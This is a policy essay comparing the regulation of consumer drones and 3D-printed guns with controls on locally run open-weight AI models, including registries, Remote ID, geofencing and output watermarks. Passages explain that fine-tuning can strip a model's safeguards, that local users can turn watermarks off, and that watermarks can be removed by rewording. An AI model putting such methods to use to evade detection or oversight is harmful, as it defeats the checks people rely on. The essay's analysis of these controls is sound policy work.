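# What Drone and 3D-Printed Gun Regulation Teaches About Locally Run AI Models

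## Drones, 3D-printed guns and locally run models, and where each can be controlled

Owners of consumer drones, 3D-printed guns and locally run AI models can use them without the designer's permission. A locally run model runs on hardware its user controls, so no provider can see or stop its use. For more than a decade, governments have tried to curb the misuse of drones and home-made guns with registration, built-in limits, bans on sharing files, controls on sale and criminal law. They have much less experience with AI models. Their experience with drones and guns is useful for models only to the extent that all three technologies can be regulated at similar points.

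### Consumer drones

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Consumer drones are usually small and battery-powered, with four rotors, a camera and a satellite-positioning receiver, and a person steers them by radio from a handset or phone. DJI, a company in Shenzhen, dominates the market, and a basic camera drone costs a few hundred dollars. People fly drones for fun and use them to film weddings, inspect roofs and survey fields. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) review of drones under 55 pounds, reports that operators have also begun to use them to deliver packages and support public-safety work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forecast in 2025 that the American commercial fleet alone would pass one million by the end of that year and reach 1.18 million by 2029.

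The drone misuse that most concerns aviation authorities is flying close to other aircraft. Existing equipment does not support two-way communication between drones and aeroplanes, according to GAO, so avoiding a collision depends on one noticing the other. People also use drones to carry contraband into prisons and to spy on neighbours. Armies use cheap drones as weapons, and *3D Printed Guns*, a guide for users of 3D printers by van der Heide and Mensley, credits simple drones carrying explosives with shaping the front line in Ukraine. Some dangerous flights happen only because the pilot did not know that an airport was near, and an on-screen warning can prevent these but will not stop deliberate misuse such as smuggling.

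### Ghost guns from kits and from printers

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, and a gun file is a design for a firearm or a firearm part. In May 2013, Cody Wilson, founder of the American group Defense Distributed, put the blueprints for the first fully printed pistol, the Liberator, online with a video of himself firing it. Police agencies then tested the pistol and found that it worked and was dangerous to the shooter as well as the target, according to *Investigating the availability of 3D-printed firearm designs on the clear web*. Most later designs are better. Van der Heide and Mensley distinguish fully printed guns, which tend to break after a few shots, from hybrids, which join a printed frame to conventional metal parts and are far more reliable.

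Volunteers design 3D-printed guns, often in online communities with strong views on gun rights, and users, rather than companies, make them. A capable printer and a supply of plastic cost about $200. Some owners treat the guns as an engineering hobby (there has been an annual competition in Florida since 2021), and others treat them as a political statement. US federal law generally lets people make a gun for themselves, but a growing number of states do not, and EU countries prohibit it.

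Misuses of 3D-printed guns range from street crime to terrorism and assassination. The gunman who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, in 2019 had 3D-printed weapons, which jammed repeatedly. Police found a partly printed pistol on the suspect in the December 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, a study of media and police reports, collected 186 cases between January 2021 and August 2023, mostly in Oceania, Europe and North America. Entry-level equipment was common in these cases.

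Printed guns are one kind of ghost gun, a privately made firearm without a serial number. The other kind is made from a kit of nearly finished parts, which a company sells and the buyer completes at home. A kit has a manufacturer, a seller and a delivery address, and a government can put pressure on all of them. Printed guns do not pass through the firearms industry at all, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Gun safety advocates warn of a surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons*.

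Much of the data still counts kit-built and printed guns together. Most ghost guns police seize are kit-built, so the total can fall while the printed share grows. This seems to have happened in New York City, where police had seized 199 ghost guns by 10 August 2026, compared with 304 in the same months of 2024. A police spokesperson said printed ones were still increasing (Kriegstein, 2026, *NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak*).

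National figures are even harder to interpret. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) traces guns for police forces, and its *Privately Made Firearms* groups together kit guns, printed guns and conversion devices (small parts that make a semi-automatic weapon fire automatically). In North Dakota, police submitted 17 privately made firearms for tracing in 2017–2021 and 998 in 2022–2023, more than New Jersey did. ATF also lists 980 conversion devices from North Dakota for 2019–2023, so almost all of the increase consists of conversion devices, perhaps from a few large seizures, rather than home-made pistols.

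### Models that run on the user's own hardware

A trained AI model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, which determine its behaviour. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send their requests there, so the developer can watch for abuse, refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

Running a model locally takes little effort. The user downloads the model from a hosting site such as Hugging Face and opens it in free software that runs it. The files range from a few gigabytes to more than a terabyte. After that, the model works without an account or an internet connection. The user can copy it, share it, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new data. Fine-tuning can also remove the developer's safeguards.

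"Open-weight" and "locally run" are not quite the same. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can see what they do much as the developer of a closed model can. A closed model could also be run locally if somebody stole its weights.

The developers are mostly companies: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France, and Meta, OpenAI and Amazon in the United States. The download is usually free, so the user's expense is the hardware, which ranges from a gaming computer to a rack of servers depending on how much memory the model needs. Moonshot puts its leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the three-trillion-parameter class (a parameter is roughly one of those numbers). That is far too large for a home computer, though smaller models can run on one.

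Locally run models have as wide a range of ordinary uses as AI in general. Start-ups, teachers and governments get tools they can adapt and keep, and independent researchers can examine a model directly, as Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel emphasise in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts growing adoption in repetitive business automation. The main worries about misuse are cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. There is already concrete evidence of the cyber risk. Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turn them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

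Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A critic in that article responds that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

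Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, too close for regulators to leave them alone and concentrate on the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Each lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released in November. Earlier flagships launched with similar lags, 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

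Other measures give a wider gap:

| Measure | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Common index, best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General capability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI, May 2026) | 4 months |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI, October 2026) | 6–7 months |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber performance by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, deliberately or not, in which case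 the lag on private tests is the more accurate estimate.

The headline figure of 93 days understates the lag in two ways. The comparisons leave out laboratories' private models, so the true frontier is further ahead. The best open-weight models also need expensive servers. For hardware that an ordinary person might own, Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that performance caught up with the frontier within a year.

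So a dangerous capability that appears in a closed model today will probably be available in a downloadable model within a year. The UK AI Security Institute treats this delay as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The delay is useful only if defenders use it to make those fixes.

### Five control points

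A control point is a stage between design and harm at which a government can apply a rule to someone. Most of the rules governments have tried apply at one of five control points.

Rules on the design or file bind whoever writes the plans or software. A drone maker, for example, can build in geofencing, software that uses satellite positioning to warn of flight in restricted areas or prevent it. Rules on tools or components bind the suppliers of whatever the finished product depends on. For guns, the current proposal is print-blocking software, which compares a print job with known gun parts and blocks it if it matches. Rules on sale bind shops, importers and websites. Rules on use bind the owner, and they work better when the authorities can identify the owner. Remote ID is meant to help with this by broadcasting a radio signal with a drone's identity and position, and the position of its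 operator or take-off point. The people who guard a potential target can take precautions without knowing who made the weapon or where it came from.

| Control point | Consumer drone | 3D-printed gun | Locally run model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design or file | Manufacturer's software, including geofencing and Remote ID | Gun files, their designers and the sites that share them | Developer's choice of training data and safeguards, and the decision to release weights |
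| Tool or component | Motors, batteries, radios, flight controllers | Printers, metal parts, ammunition | Processors and memory |
| Sale | Retailers and importers of finished drones | No sale of the gun itself; sellers of kits, printers and parts | Usually no sale; hosting sites take the place of shops, and hardware has sellers |
| Use | Registration, pilot rules, radio detection | Licences, bans on making or possession, penalties | Penalties after the fact; no provider watches |
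| Target | Detection equipment at airports and prisons | Metal detectors and guards | Repaired software, screening of DNA orders |

The drone column is the fullest because drones are manufactured goods. They have serial numbers, they come from a limited number of companies that want to stay in business, and they fly in the open where people can see them. Most people buy their drones, although a determined person can build one from parts.

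A printed gun doesn't pass through a factory or a shop, so it can't be controlled at either. Its maker still needs physical items: a printer, materials, ammunition and usually some metal parts. Making the gun also takes time and some competence. The file can be copied perfectly, but the guns made from it vary in quality, as the Halle attacker discovered.

With a model, the file is the finished product. Every copy works as well as the original, the thousandth takes no more effort to make than the first, and the only physical requirement is computing hardware that millions of people and firms already own for other reasons. Nobody can recall a released model, whereas a drone company can send a software update to drones that still connect to it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* states that a developer cannot roll back a system after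 releasing its weights, although stopping further downloads can slow the spread.

The top row suggests that a model may be easier to control than a gun design before release, though it is probably harder to control afterwards. A skilled hobbyist can design a gun, whereas training a model near the frontier takes enormous computing resources and specialised staff, so few organisations can do it and governments know which ones they are.

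The bottom row also leaves room for control. The text, code and instructions a model produces can hurt someone only if they reach a vulnerable computer, a laboratory or a gullible person, and some of these can be made harder to exploit. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder a would-be bioterrorist whichever model he had used.

### How to judge whether a control reduced misuse

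If recorded misuse falls after a government adopts a rule, the fall has to be compared with what would have happened without the rule. Asher (2026), in *How New ATF Firearms Trace Data Helps Tell A Story*, reports that the number of guns ATF traces fell slightly in 2025, for the second year running, and guesses that one reason is that Americans have bought fewer guns each year since 2020. A gun law adopted in those years could therefore have been followed by a small decline in traces even if it had no effect. The usual check is a comparison with similar places that did not adopt the rule, or with similar weapons that it did not cover.

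The next difficulty is displacement, a shift of misuse to another tool, source or place when one route closes. Suppose a city bans gun kits. In the year before the ban, its police recover 800 ghost guns and 4,000 crime guns with serial numbers. In the year after, they recover 500 ghost guns and 4,200 crime guns with serial numbers. Ghost gun recoveries have fallen by 300, but recoveries of serialised guns have risen by 200, so the total has fallen by only 100.

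How much did the ban achieve? If nothing else changed, 200 of the 300 missing ghost guns have reappeared as ordinary ones: two-thirds displacement and a net reduction of 100. Now suppose that in a comparable city without a ban, ghost-gun recoveries stayed level and serialised recoveries rose by 5%. Five per cent of 4,000 is 200, so the rise would have happened regardless, there was no displacement, and the ban deserves credit for the full 300. Suppose instead that serialised recoveries in the other city fell by 2.5%. The first city should then have seen 3,900 and actually saw 4,200, an excess of 300 that cancels the gain completely. In general:

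*net reduction = (expected ghost guns − actual ghost guns) − (actual serialised guns − expected serialised guns)*

The police know the two actual numbers, but the answer depends at least as much on the two expected numbers, which somebody has to estimate. Even complete displacement might have some benefit here, since a serial number can lead detectives to a gun's first retail buyer.

*Everytown Releases Annual Crime Gun Recovery Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Everytown for Gun Safety, found that recoveries of ghost guns from Polymer80, once the leading kit maker, fell by 43% between 2022 and 2024, while the share of crime guns made by Glock rose from 18% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. These figures don't establish that criminals switched to Glocks, because they cover different periods and overall recoveries were falling, so Glock's share could have risen even if the number of Glocks recovered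 did not.

Michigan Public's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) gives a better hint of displacement. In it, David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence, says that printed guns are spreading fastest in the places with the strongest gun laws. We would expect this if people print guns because they cannot easily buy them, but it is not proof, since police in those places may also be looking hardest for printed guns.

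Pucino's observation also matters for marginal risk, the harm that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. Supporters of printed guns argue that a criminal can get a gun more easily on the street. In much of the United States they are probably right, and a gun file adds little risk there. In a country with few illegal guns, the same file adds much more.

The baseline for judging the risk of a new open-weight model is what people can already download or look up. OpenAI applied this standard in 2025 when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss model for malicious tasks under controlled conditions, concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models, and released it. Petropoulos and colleagues object that each release raises the baseline for the next one, so a long series of releases can add a lot of risk even if every developer is right that its own model added little.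 The comparison still seems right for a single release, because withholding something that people already have protects nobody, but it is a poor guide to the combined risk of a series.

Finally, records can grow because police look harder. Traces of privately made firearms rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023, and ATF attributes this both to more guns and to officers learning to recognise and report them. Training is far from complete across the country's some 700,000 officers in about 18,000 agencies. In August 2024 the bureau also improved its reporting system to capture printed guns better, so later counts may well rise for that reason alone. If a rule takes effect during a training campaign, recorded cases can rise and make the rule look like a failure even if it works.

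ATF warns that traced guns are not a random sample, that police do not trace every gun used in crime, and that some traced guns were not used in crime. By Asher's count, under 10% of traces follow a violent crime.

Even this flawed kind of record is missing for locally run models. Police can count the pistols they seize, but a model on a private computer leaves nothing comparable unless investigators seize the machine, and a phishing email or piece of malicious code may not show which model wrote it. Developers of closed models can search their own logs for abuse and publish what they find. Published cases will therefore tend to overstate closed models' share of misuse, and a low count for local models is weak evidence that people are not misusing them.

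## Registering owners and identifying devices

Registration is the mildest rule governments have placed on drone owners, since it forbids nothing. The owner gives a name and address, pays a small fee and puts a number on the aircraft. The authorities hope that people who have given their names will fly more carefully, and that police can find the ones who don't. Both depend on somebody being able to read the number, which is difficult when the drone is 300 feet up, so the FAA later added Remote ID.

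### The American drone registry

In late 2015 the FAA expected tens of thousands of new drones to start flying after the holidays, many flown by people who knew nothing about airspace. It wrote a registration rule in about three months and published it on 16 December. Owners of drones weighing between 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and 55 pounds had to register for $5 and renew every three years. Hobbyists received one number to put on all their aircraft, while businesses had to register each aircraft separately.

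In May 2017, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the registration rule for hobbyists. About 760,000 of them had registered by then, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won’t Fly*. John Taylor, whom Lawfare describes as an everyday citizen who enjoyed flying model aircraft, had brought the case. The court ruled for him because Congress had told the FAA in 2012 that it "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", according to Justia's *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017). The judges concluded, "We must follow the statute as written," as quoted in the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, and did not decide whether registration made flying safer.

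Congress then changed the statute with a December 2017 law that put the rule back into effect, as the D.C. Circuit (2018) noted in a later case. Rupprecht Law, a drone-law practice, reproduces the law's text.

The 250-gram threshold is still in place. Drones below it are exempt only when flown for recreation, so someone who uses one to photograph houses for an estate agent has to register it. The exemption covers a large and growing class of aircraft. DJI sells its Mini drones as weighing under 249 grams, and ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by an FAA-funded group of universities, put about 32% of the 2,187 drones it classified by weight in the lightest category, with a rising trend. The EU also requires operators of lighter drones to register if the drone has a camera and is not a toy, and Britain extended its registration rules down to 100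 grams for many drones in January 2026. Lowering the threshold makes more ordinary flyers register but gives smugglers no more reason to do so.

### What the registry counts

The registry passed one million entries in January 2018, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S.-Registered Drones Now Number 1 Million* (2018). It grew for about three more years, then shrank. The 2020 figures below come from a National Academy of Public Administration review, which the FAA passed on to Congress in *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). The latest figures come from the FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025).

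| Date | Recreational | Commercial and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 878,000 | 122,000 | 1,000,000 |
| March 2020 | 1,117,900 | 441,709 | 1,559,609 |
| April 2025 | 456,169 | 415,095 | 871,264 |
| November 2025 | 371,334 | 466,179 | 837,513 |

Most of the fall probably happened because owners let their registrations lapse. DroneXL (2021) reported that recreational registrations dropped by 60% in February 2021 and commercial ones by 27%, at about the time the first three-year terms after the rule's return were expiring. It asked how many people knew they had to renew. The FAA may also have changed its counting method after 2022, as ASSURE suspected. The market has slowed a little as well. About 126,000 commercial operators registered new equipment in 2025, compared with 135,000 in 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA reports lower drone commercial registrations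 but stronger forecast growth*.

Recreational flyers register themselves rather than each aircraft, so even an accurate total of registrations would not give the number of drones. In the FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*, recreational flyers who called themselves drone operators owned an average of 1.6 aircraft, and those who called themselves model-aircraft operators owned an average of 13.8.

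Nobody has a reliable estimate of the compliance rate for drone registration. The Academy's panel estimated in 2020 that owners were failing to register as many as 200,000 aircraft, and complained that the FAA did not track non-compliance. The FAA pointed out that it counted registrations every week and that each one was an act of compliance, but calculating a rate also requires the number of people who should have registered. When inspectors found an unregistered flyer, they generally offered counselling about the rules and kept fines for high-profile cases.

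The panel also wanted the FAA to explore a software lock that would keep a new drone on the ground until its owner confirmed that he had registered and passed a short test. The FAA rejected the idea, so its registry still depends on owners knowing that they must register and choosing to do so.

### How Remote ID works

A registration number painted on a drone is of little use until someone recovers the drone. Los Angeles International Airport documented 205 reports of nearby drones from April 2016 onwards but identified and contacted the operator only once, according to Defense Daily. The FAA published the Remote ID rule in January 2021 to make drones identifiable in flight and began enforcing it against operators in March 2024.

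An owner can comply by buying a drone with a built-in transmitter or by attaching a separate module. Owners without either may fly at designated sites, mostly used by model-aircraft clubs and schools. From take-off to shutdown the transmitter sends a message at least once a second over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The message contains:

- an identifier, usually the serial number of the drone or module
- the drone's position, altitude and speed
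- the position of the operator's controls (built-in transmitter) or of the take-off point (module)
- the time and, for built-in transmitters, any emergency status

Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up this message. A company that supplies dedicated receivers told ASSURE that the range is about 3 nautical miles in towns and 7 in the country. The message does not include a name. To get one, an officer has to look up the serial number in the FAA's registry, which is closed to the public.

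The officer may not need the name, though, because a built-in transmitter shows where the pilot is standing. In data from 166 receivers at 64 American sites, which DroneXL (2026) summarises, over 92% of flights stayed within half a nautical mile of the operator. Officers who receive the signal in a patrol car can drive to the pilot, but they have to be quick because most flights last under 35 minutes.

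The FAA originally proposed that drones also report over the internet to a central service. It dropped that requirement after public opposition and technical difficulties, and argued that a local broadcast was cheaper and would still work if the network failed. However, a local broadcast leaves no record if nobody is receiving it.

### Where the chain breaks

The first gap in identification is that some drones have no Remote ID transmitter. Light drones flown for fun are exempt from the requirement to carry one, and home-built drones lack one unless their owners add a module. By April 2025, the FAA's records showed Remote ID equipment for 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones. The true shares were probably higher, because some owners of new drones had not updated their entries.

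Owners seem much more likely to comply with Remote ID when the manufacturer has built it into the drone. In a count of registered aircraft from DJI and three other makers, Rupprecht Law found that 62% appeared not to comply, and that owners whose drones lacked the built-in version had hardly ever added a module. The group included only about 7,500 aircraft, so the percentage is a poor guide to the whole fleet, but the difference between the two kinds of equipment is striking. The DJI Mini 4 Pro also supports this point. It accounted for 19% of the drones in the 64-site data, so many of these small aircraft broadcast, perhaps including some whose owners aren't required to.

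The other breaks are on the ground. There may be no receiver in range, the officer may have no access to the registry, or the entry may be missing or out of date. These losses multiply. Suppose that 70% of drones near an airport broadcast, that someone is listening during 30% of flights, that officers can reach the registry in time in half of cases, and that 80% of serial numbers lead to a current entry. If the four are independent, police can name the owner during

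0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.084

or about 8% of flights. Driving to the operator's position needs only the first two steps and is possible for up to 21%. These numbers are invented, but they show why more receivers would help twice over, and why a smuggler who flies without a transmitter defeats the system completely: his first number is zero.

### What police knew, and what the FAA has fixed

GAO's *Drones* (2024) examined how far police could use the system. Between July 2022 and June 2024, its auditors read the FAA's plans and guidance, questioned federal officials and interviewed 23 police and drone-industry groups. They chose the groups largely from members of FAA advisory committees and on the recommendation of others in the field, so the sample does not represent American policing and probably favoured people who followed drone policy.

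Even so, the state, local and tribal police agencies knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. One local force thought it could be helpful but did not know how to use it. A large metropolitan department had expected direct access to owners' details but found it had none. To identify an owner, police had to send the drone's serial number to one of the FAA's 25 law-enforcement agents, who typically answered within 48 hours. Those agents covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling. Registered operators made an estimated 38.4 million drone flights in 2024. All seven police agencies that discussed the need to go through an agent told GAO it would significantly delay a response.

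GAO made four recommendations and had closed two by June 2026. The FAA had built a lookup tool called DiSCVR, which lets authorised officers search for records by serial or registration number, and had begun teaching police about it. GAO closed the training recommendation based on slides from a March 2026 conference in Virginia, which are weak evidence that the average patrol officer has heard of Remote ID.

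Access to DiSCVR is still limited. Most police reach it through an intermediary, and direct access requires sponsorship from the Department of Homeland Security. In March 2026 it was running at 25 of the 78 regional intelligence-sharing offices that are due to get it, according to Autonomy Global's *DiSCVR*. The Justice Department chose not to take part. GAO's other two recommendations remain open. Homeland Security has not shown that it has finished a plan for its own Remote ID app, and the FAA is relying on a forthcoming rule on long-distance flights to settle how drones might report over a network.

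The tool also cannot detect a drone, and an empty result does not prove that a flight is illegal. The FAA says the tool's main benefit is ruling people out, so that officers can concentrate on the drones they cannot explain. This may be the system's most realistic use. Justice Department officials similarly told GAO that Remote ID might help them separate registered drones from unregistered ones that could have a criminal purpose. But police need radar, cameras or eyesight to notice a drone that isn't broadcasting Remote ID, and many such drones are harmless.

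### Careless and determined users

Defenders of registration usually claim that it deters careless flyers and helps trace some offenders, though they accept that determined offenders will evade it. They are clearly right about evasion, but the evidence for deterrence is weaker than one might expect.

In the 64-site data, 58% of flights in mapped areas around airports went above the altitude limits on the FAA's maps, according to DroneXL. All of these drones were broadcasting an identity. Some pilots, though probably not most, may have had special permission to fly higher, so the figure is not a rate of lawbreaking. The others may not have known the limits, or may have known them and expected no consequences. It is also hard to compare behaviour before and after the rule, because the receivers record only drones with Remote ID.

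The registry is more likely to help by educating owners. The FAA uses it to email them about wildfires, major sporting events and other reasons not to fly, and the Academy's panel judged this a success. The emails reach only registered owners, but the careless ones among them are the people a warning can help.

Tracing should have improved since the period when 205 reports led to only one operator being found. When the authorities restricted flights over part of Indianapolis in July 2024, ASSURE's researchers could plot the drones that flew during the restriction and where they had taken off. This shows that tracing is technically possible where a receiver is in place, but not how often police do it.

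Penalties may matter more now that the FAA has announced a fast-track scheme, in April 2026, for first-time offenders in less serious cases. They can accept a reduced fine or suspension by admitting liability and giving up the right to appeal. The American Association of Airport Executives expects the scheme to let the agency pursue more cases (*Regulatory Alert*, 2026). Whether it deters anyone will depend on what share of detected violations lead to a penalty, which a count of penalties alone would not show.

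### Registering models and their users

A registry of advanced AI models would be short, because few organisations can train one. The EU has the beginnings of such a registry, since a developer must notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This gives the regulator someone to contact and a way to attach duties before release. After release, the registry entry is more like the approval of an aircraft design than a number plate, because it covers the model as a whole and every downloaded copy is identical.

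A regulator could identify exact copies of a model by a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Hosting sites could use it to spot a particular model, and investigators could use it to recognise one on a seized computer. But any change to the file produces a different hash, and people routinely change these files for innocent reasons, such as fine-tuning a model or compressing it to fit a smaller machine.

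A developer could go further by hiding a slightly different pattern in the weights of each download and recording who received it. Investigators might then be able to trace a copy to the person who first downloaded it, much as a gun kit's serial number can help them find its first buyer. But every downloader would have to prove their identity. One person could also repost a copy for everyone else to use, and all of those copies would carry the pattern assigned to that person.

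A more basic problem with registering users is that police can see a drone and ask its pilot for proof of registration, but they can't see someone running a model at home. Compliance would in practice be voluntary. Drone owners let a $5 registration lapse in large numbers even though they fly in public. A registry of model users would mostly list companies, universities and hobbyists, and would be nearly useless for finding criminals. Companies that rent out computing power or host models can check their customers' identities, but not those of people who run models on their own machines.

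The mailing list is the part of drone registration that does carry over to AI models. If researchers find a hidden backdoor or a serious flaw in a released model, telling the people running it is the next best thing to a recall. Businesses have good reason to want that warning and would probably sign up without a legal duty. A voluntary list seems worth setting up, and it is much cheaper than a compulsory registry.

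A fixed computing-power threshold for AI models would go out of date faster than the 250-gram weight threshold for drones has. A drone's weight is a fair guide to the damage it can do in a collision, and that relationship doesn't change. The computing power used to train a model is a looser guide to what the model can do, and developers keep getting more capability from smaller models.

### Marks in a model's output

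Remote ID works, when it does, because the manufacturer builds a transmitter into the drone and most owners leave it alone. A locally run model has no equivalent. The weights are only data, and the software that runs them doesn't need to send data to anyone. A developer could ship a program that reports each use to a server, but the user can disconnect the computer or run the weights in different software.

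The nearest substitute is a mark in the model's output. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems, including open-source ones, to mark their output as machine-made in a form that software can detect. One method attaches a signed record to an image or video file stating how it was made. This works well for a newspaper that wants to prove where a photograph came from, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and plain text has nowhere to store it.

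A watermark puts the signal in the content itself. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the program that runs the model uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest before it picks each token (a word or piece of a word). It then nudges the choice towards green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count them. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and a passage of T tokens contains G green ones, the test is

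z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary writing should contain about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. A passage with 140 has a z-score of 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million passages. If somebody rewords it until only 110 are green, the z-score falls to 1.4, which is too low for a teacher or detective to conclude anything.

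Watermarking is useful when a model runs on a company's servers, because the user has no access to the program that adds the watermark. Someone who runs the model on his own computer controls that program, so he can turn the watermark off without any skill at disguising text. The weights work well without it.

Developers can instead try to train the model itself to watermark its text. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Gu and colleagues trained models to produce watermarked text that detectors could reliably recognise, without any help from the surrounding program. The models lost the watermark when the researchers fine-tuned them further on normal text. The watermark may therefore survive if a user leaves the model unchanged, but can disappear when someone adapts it for ordinary purposes. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues proved that,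 under fairly natural assumptions, an attacker who can judge quality and make small random changes can remove any watermark without spoiling the content. This result also applies to closed models, but a local user rarely needs such an attack to remove a watermark.

Even a watermark that survived would reveal much less than Remote ID. It could show which model wrote a phishing email but not who sent it, because every copy of the model would leave the same mark. A missing watermark would reveal even less. Police can still see that a drone without a signal is a drone, and can treat the missing signal as a reason to look more closely, but an unmarked paragraph might come from a model with its watermark switched off, a model that never had one, or a person.

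Identification is more likely to work when a model has to connect to someone else's computer. A bank or online shop can refuse automated visitors that lack a credential tied to a responsible person or company, without needing to know which model is making the request or where it runs. Criminals could still get in by stealing a credential or pretending to be human. But the bank can enforce the requirement on its own systems, which a developer cannot do with a model that someone has already downloaded.

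## Flight limits built into drones

Unlike registration, geofencing requires no action by the owner, so it can prevent a drone from taking off beside a runway even if the owner doesn't know the runway is there. DJI began building such limits into its drones in 2013 and replaced most of them with warnings in 2024 and 2025. That reversal was a chance to measure how much the limits had achieved, but the evidence is disappointing.

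### How DJI's geofencing worked

A geofenced drone compares its satellite position with a stored map of restricted areas, usually drawn as circles or polygons. On some drones a match cuts the rotors or triggers an emergency landing, according to *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021). DJI's response was gentler and depended on the type of zone. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, describe four types:

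- **Warning zone:** the app showed a message and the drone flew normally.
- **Enhanced warning zone:** the drone would not fly until the user overrode the restriction in the app.
- **Authorisation zone:** the user had to unlock the flight with a verified DJI account.
- **Restricted zone:** the drone refused to fly unless DJI itself agreed to unlock it.

DJI's restricted zone around an airport was a circle whose radius depended on the airport's size and shape. Outside the circle, the altitude limit started at 66 feet and rose at a 15-degree angle for up to a mile. A drone 1,000 feet outside the circle could climb to 66 + 1,000 × tan 15°, or about 334 feet. This let people photograph a house near an airport while keeping their drones low.

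The system depended on an accurate map. In downtown Tampa, Wallace and colleagues noticed that the centres of DJI's heliport zones did not always match the landing pads. The UK Civil Aviation Authority warns pilots not to rely solely on a manufacturer's airspace data, because it is not always accurate. Temporary restrictions are even harder to handle, since the area around a wildfire may close at short notice and the drone has to receive the new boundary before it takes off.

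Determined users could also get around the limits. *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security, concluded that no-fly maps prevented accidental entry but that malicious operators could buy countermeasures online.

### From refusal to warning

No American regulator ever required geofencing. In 2015, after close calls at John F. Kennedy Airport, Senator Chuck Schumer introduced a bill to require it in every drone sold in the United States, but the bill stalled. Leswing (2015) wrote in *Fortune* that this might not matter, because the industry seemed to want to deal with the problem on its own.

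DJI loosened its system that same year by letting owners with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves, though not those around national-security sites. This helped people with a good reason to fly and gave DJI a record of who had unlocked which zones. The company updated the technology again in October 2018, after AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, helped evaluate it.

The larger change began in January 2024, when DJI replaced its old zones in Britain and several EU countries, including Belgium, France and Germany. DJI made the change in the United States on 13 January 2025. According to DJI (2025), the app now displays FAA airspace data, and the former restricted zones have become enhanced warning zones, where pilots see an alert but can carry on. DJI extended the change to its remaining markets from 17 November 2025, according to DroneDJ's *DJI’s global drone geofencing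 update puts pilots in charge* (2025).

DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and they had chosen Remote ID and pilot training over compulsory geofencing. DJI's airport zones followed an international standard that did not always match the FAA's maps, which confused pilots. Under the old system, a pilot could also get instant permission from LAANC, the FAA's automated approval service, and then have to wait while DJI staff reviewed a separate application. Police and rescue teams also had to wait for DJI's review.

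The delays are the strongest of these reasons. The argument that operators are responsible is weaker, because they were just as responsible while the limits were in place. Remote ID is a poor substitute for the limits because it doesn't keep a drone out of restricted airspace.

DJI could perhaps have dealt with the delays by unlocking a drone automatically whenever the FAA approved its flight. More pilots seem to be getting approval. Researchers found FAA approval for only 7% of the flights they detected around Daytona Beach's airport in Florida in 2019, according to Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*. In 2024, ASSURE matched 53% of flights there to an approval.

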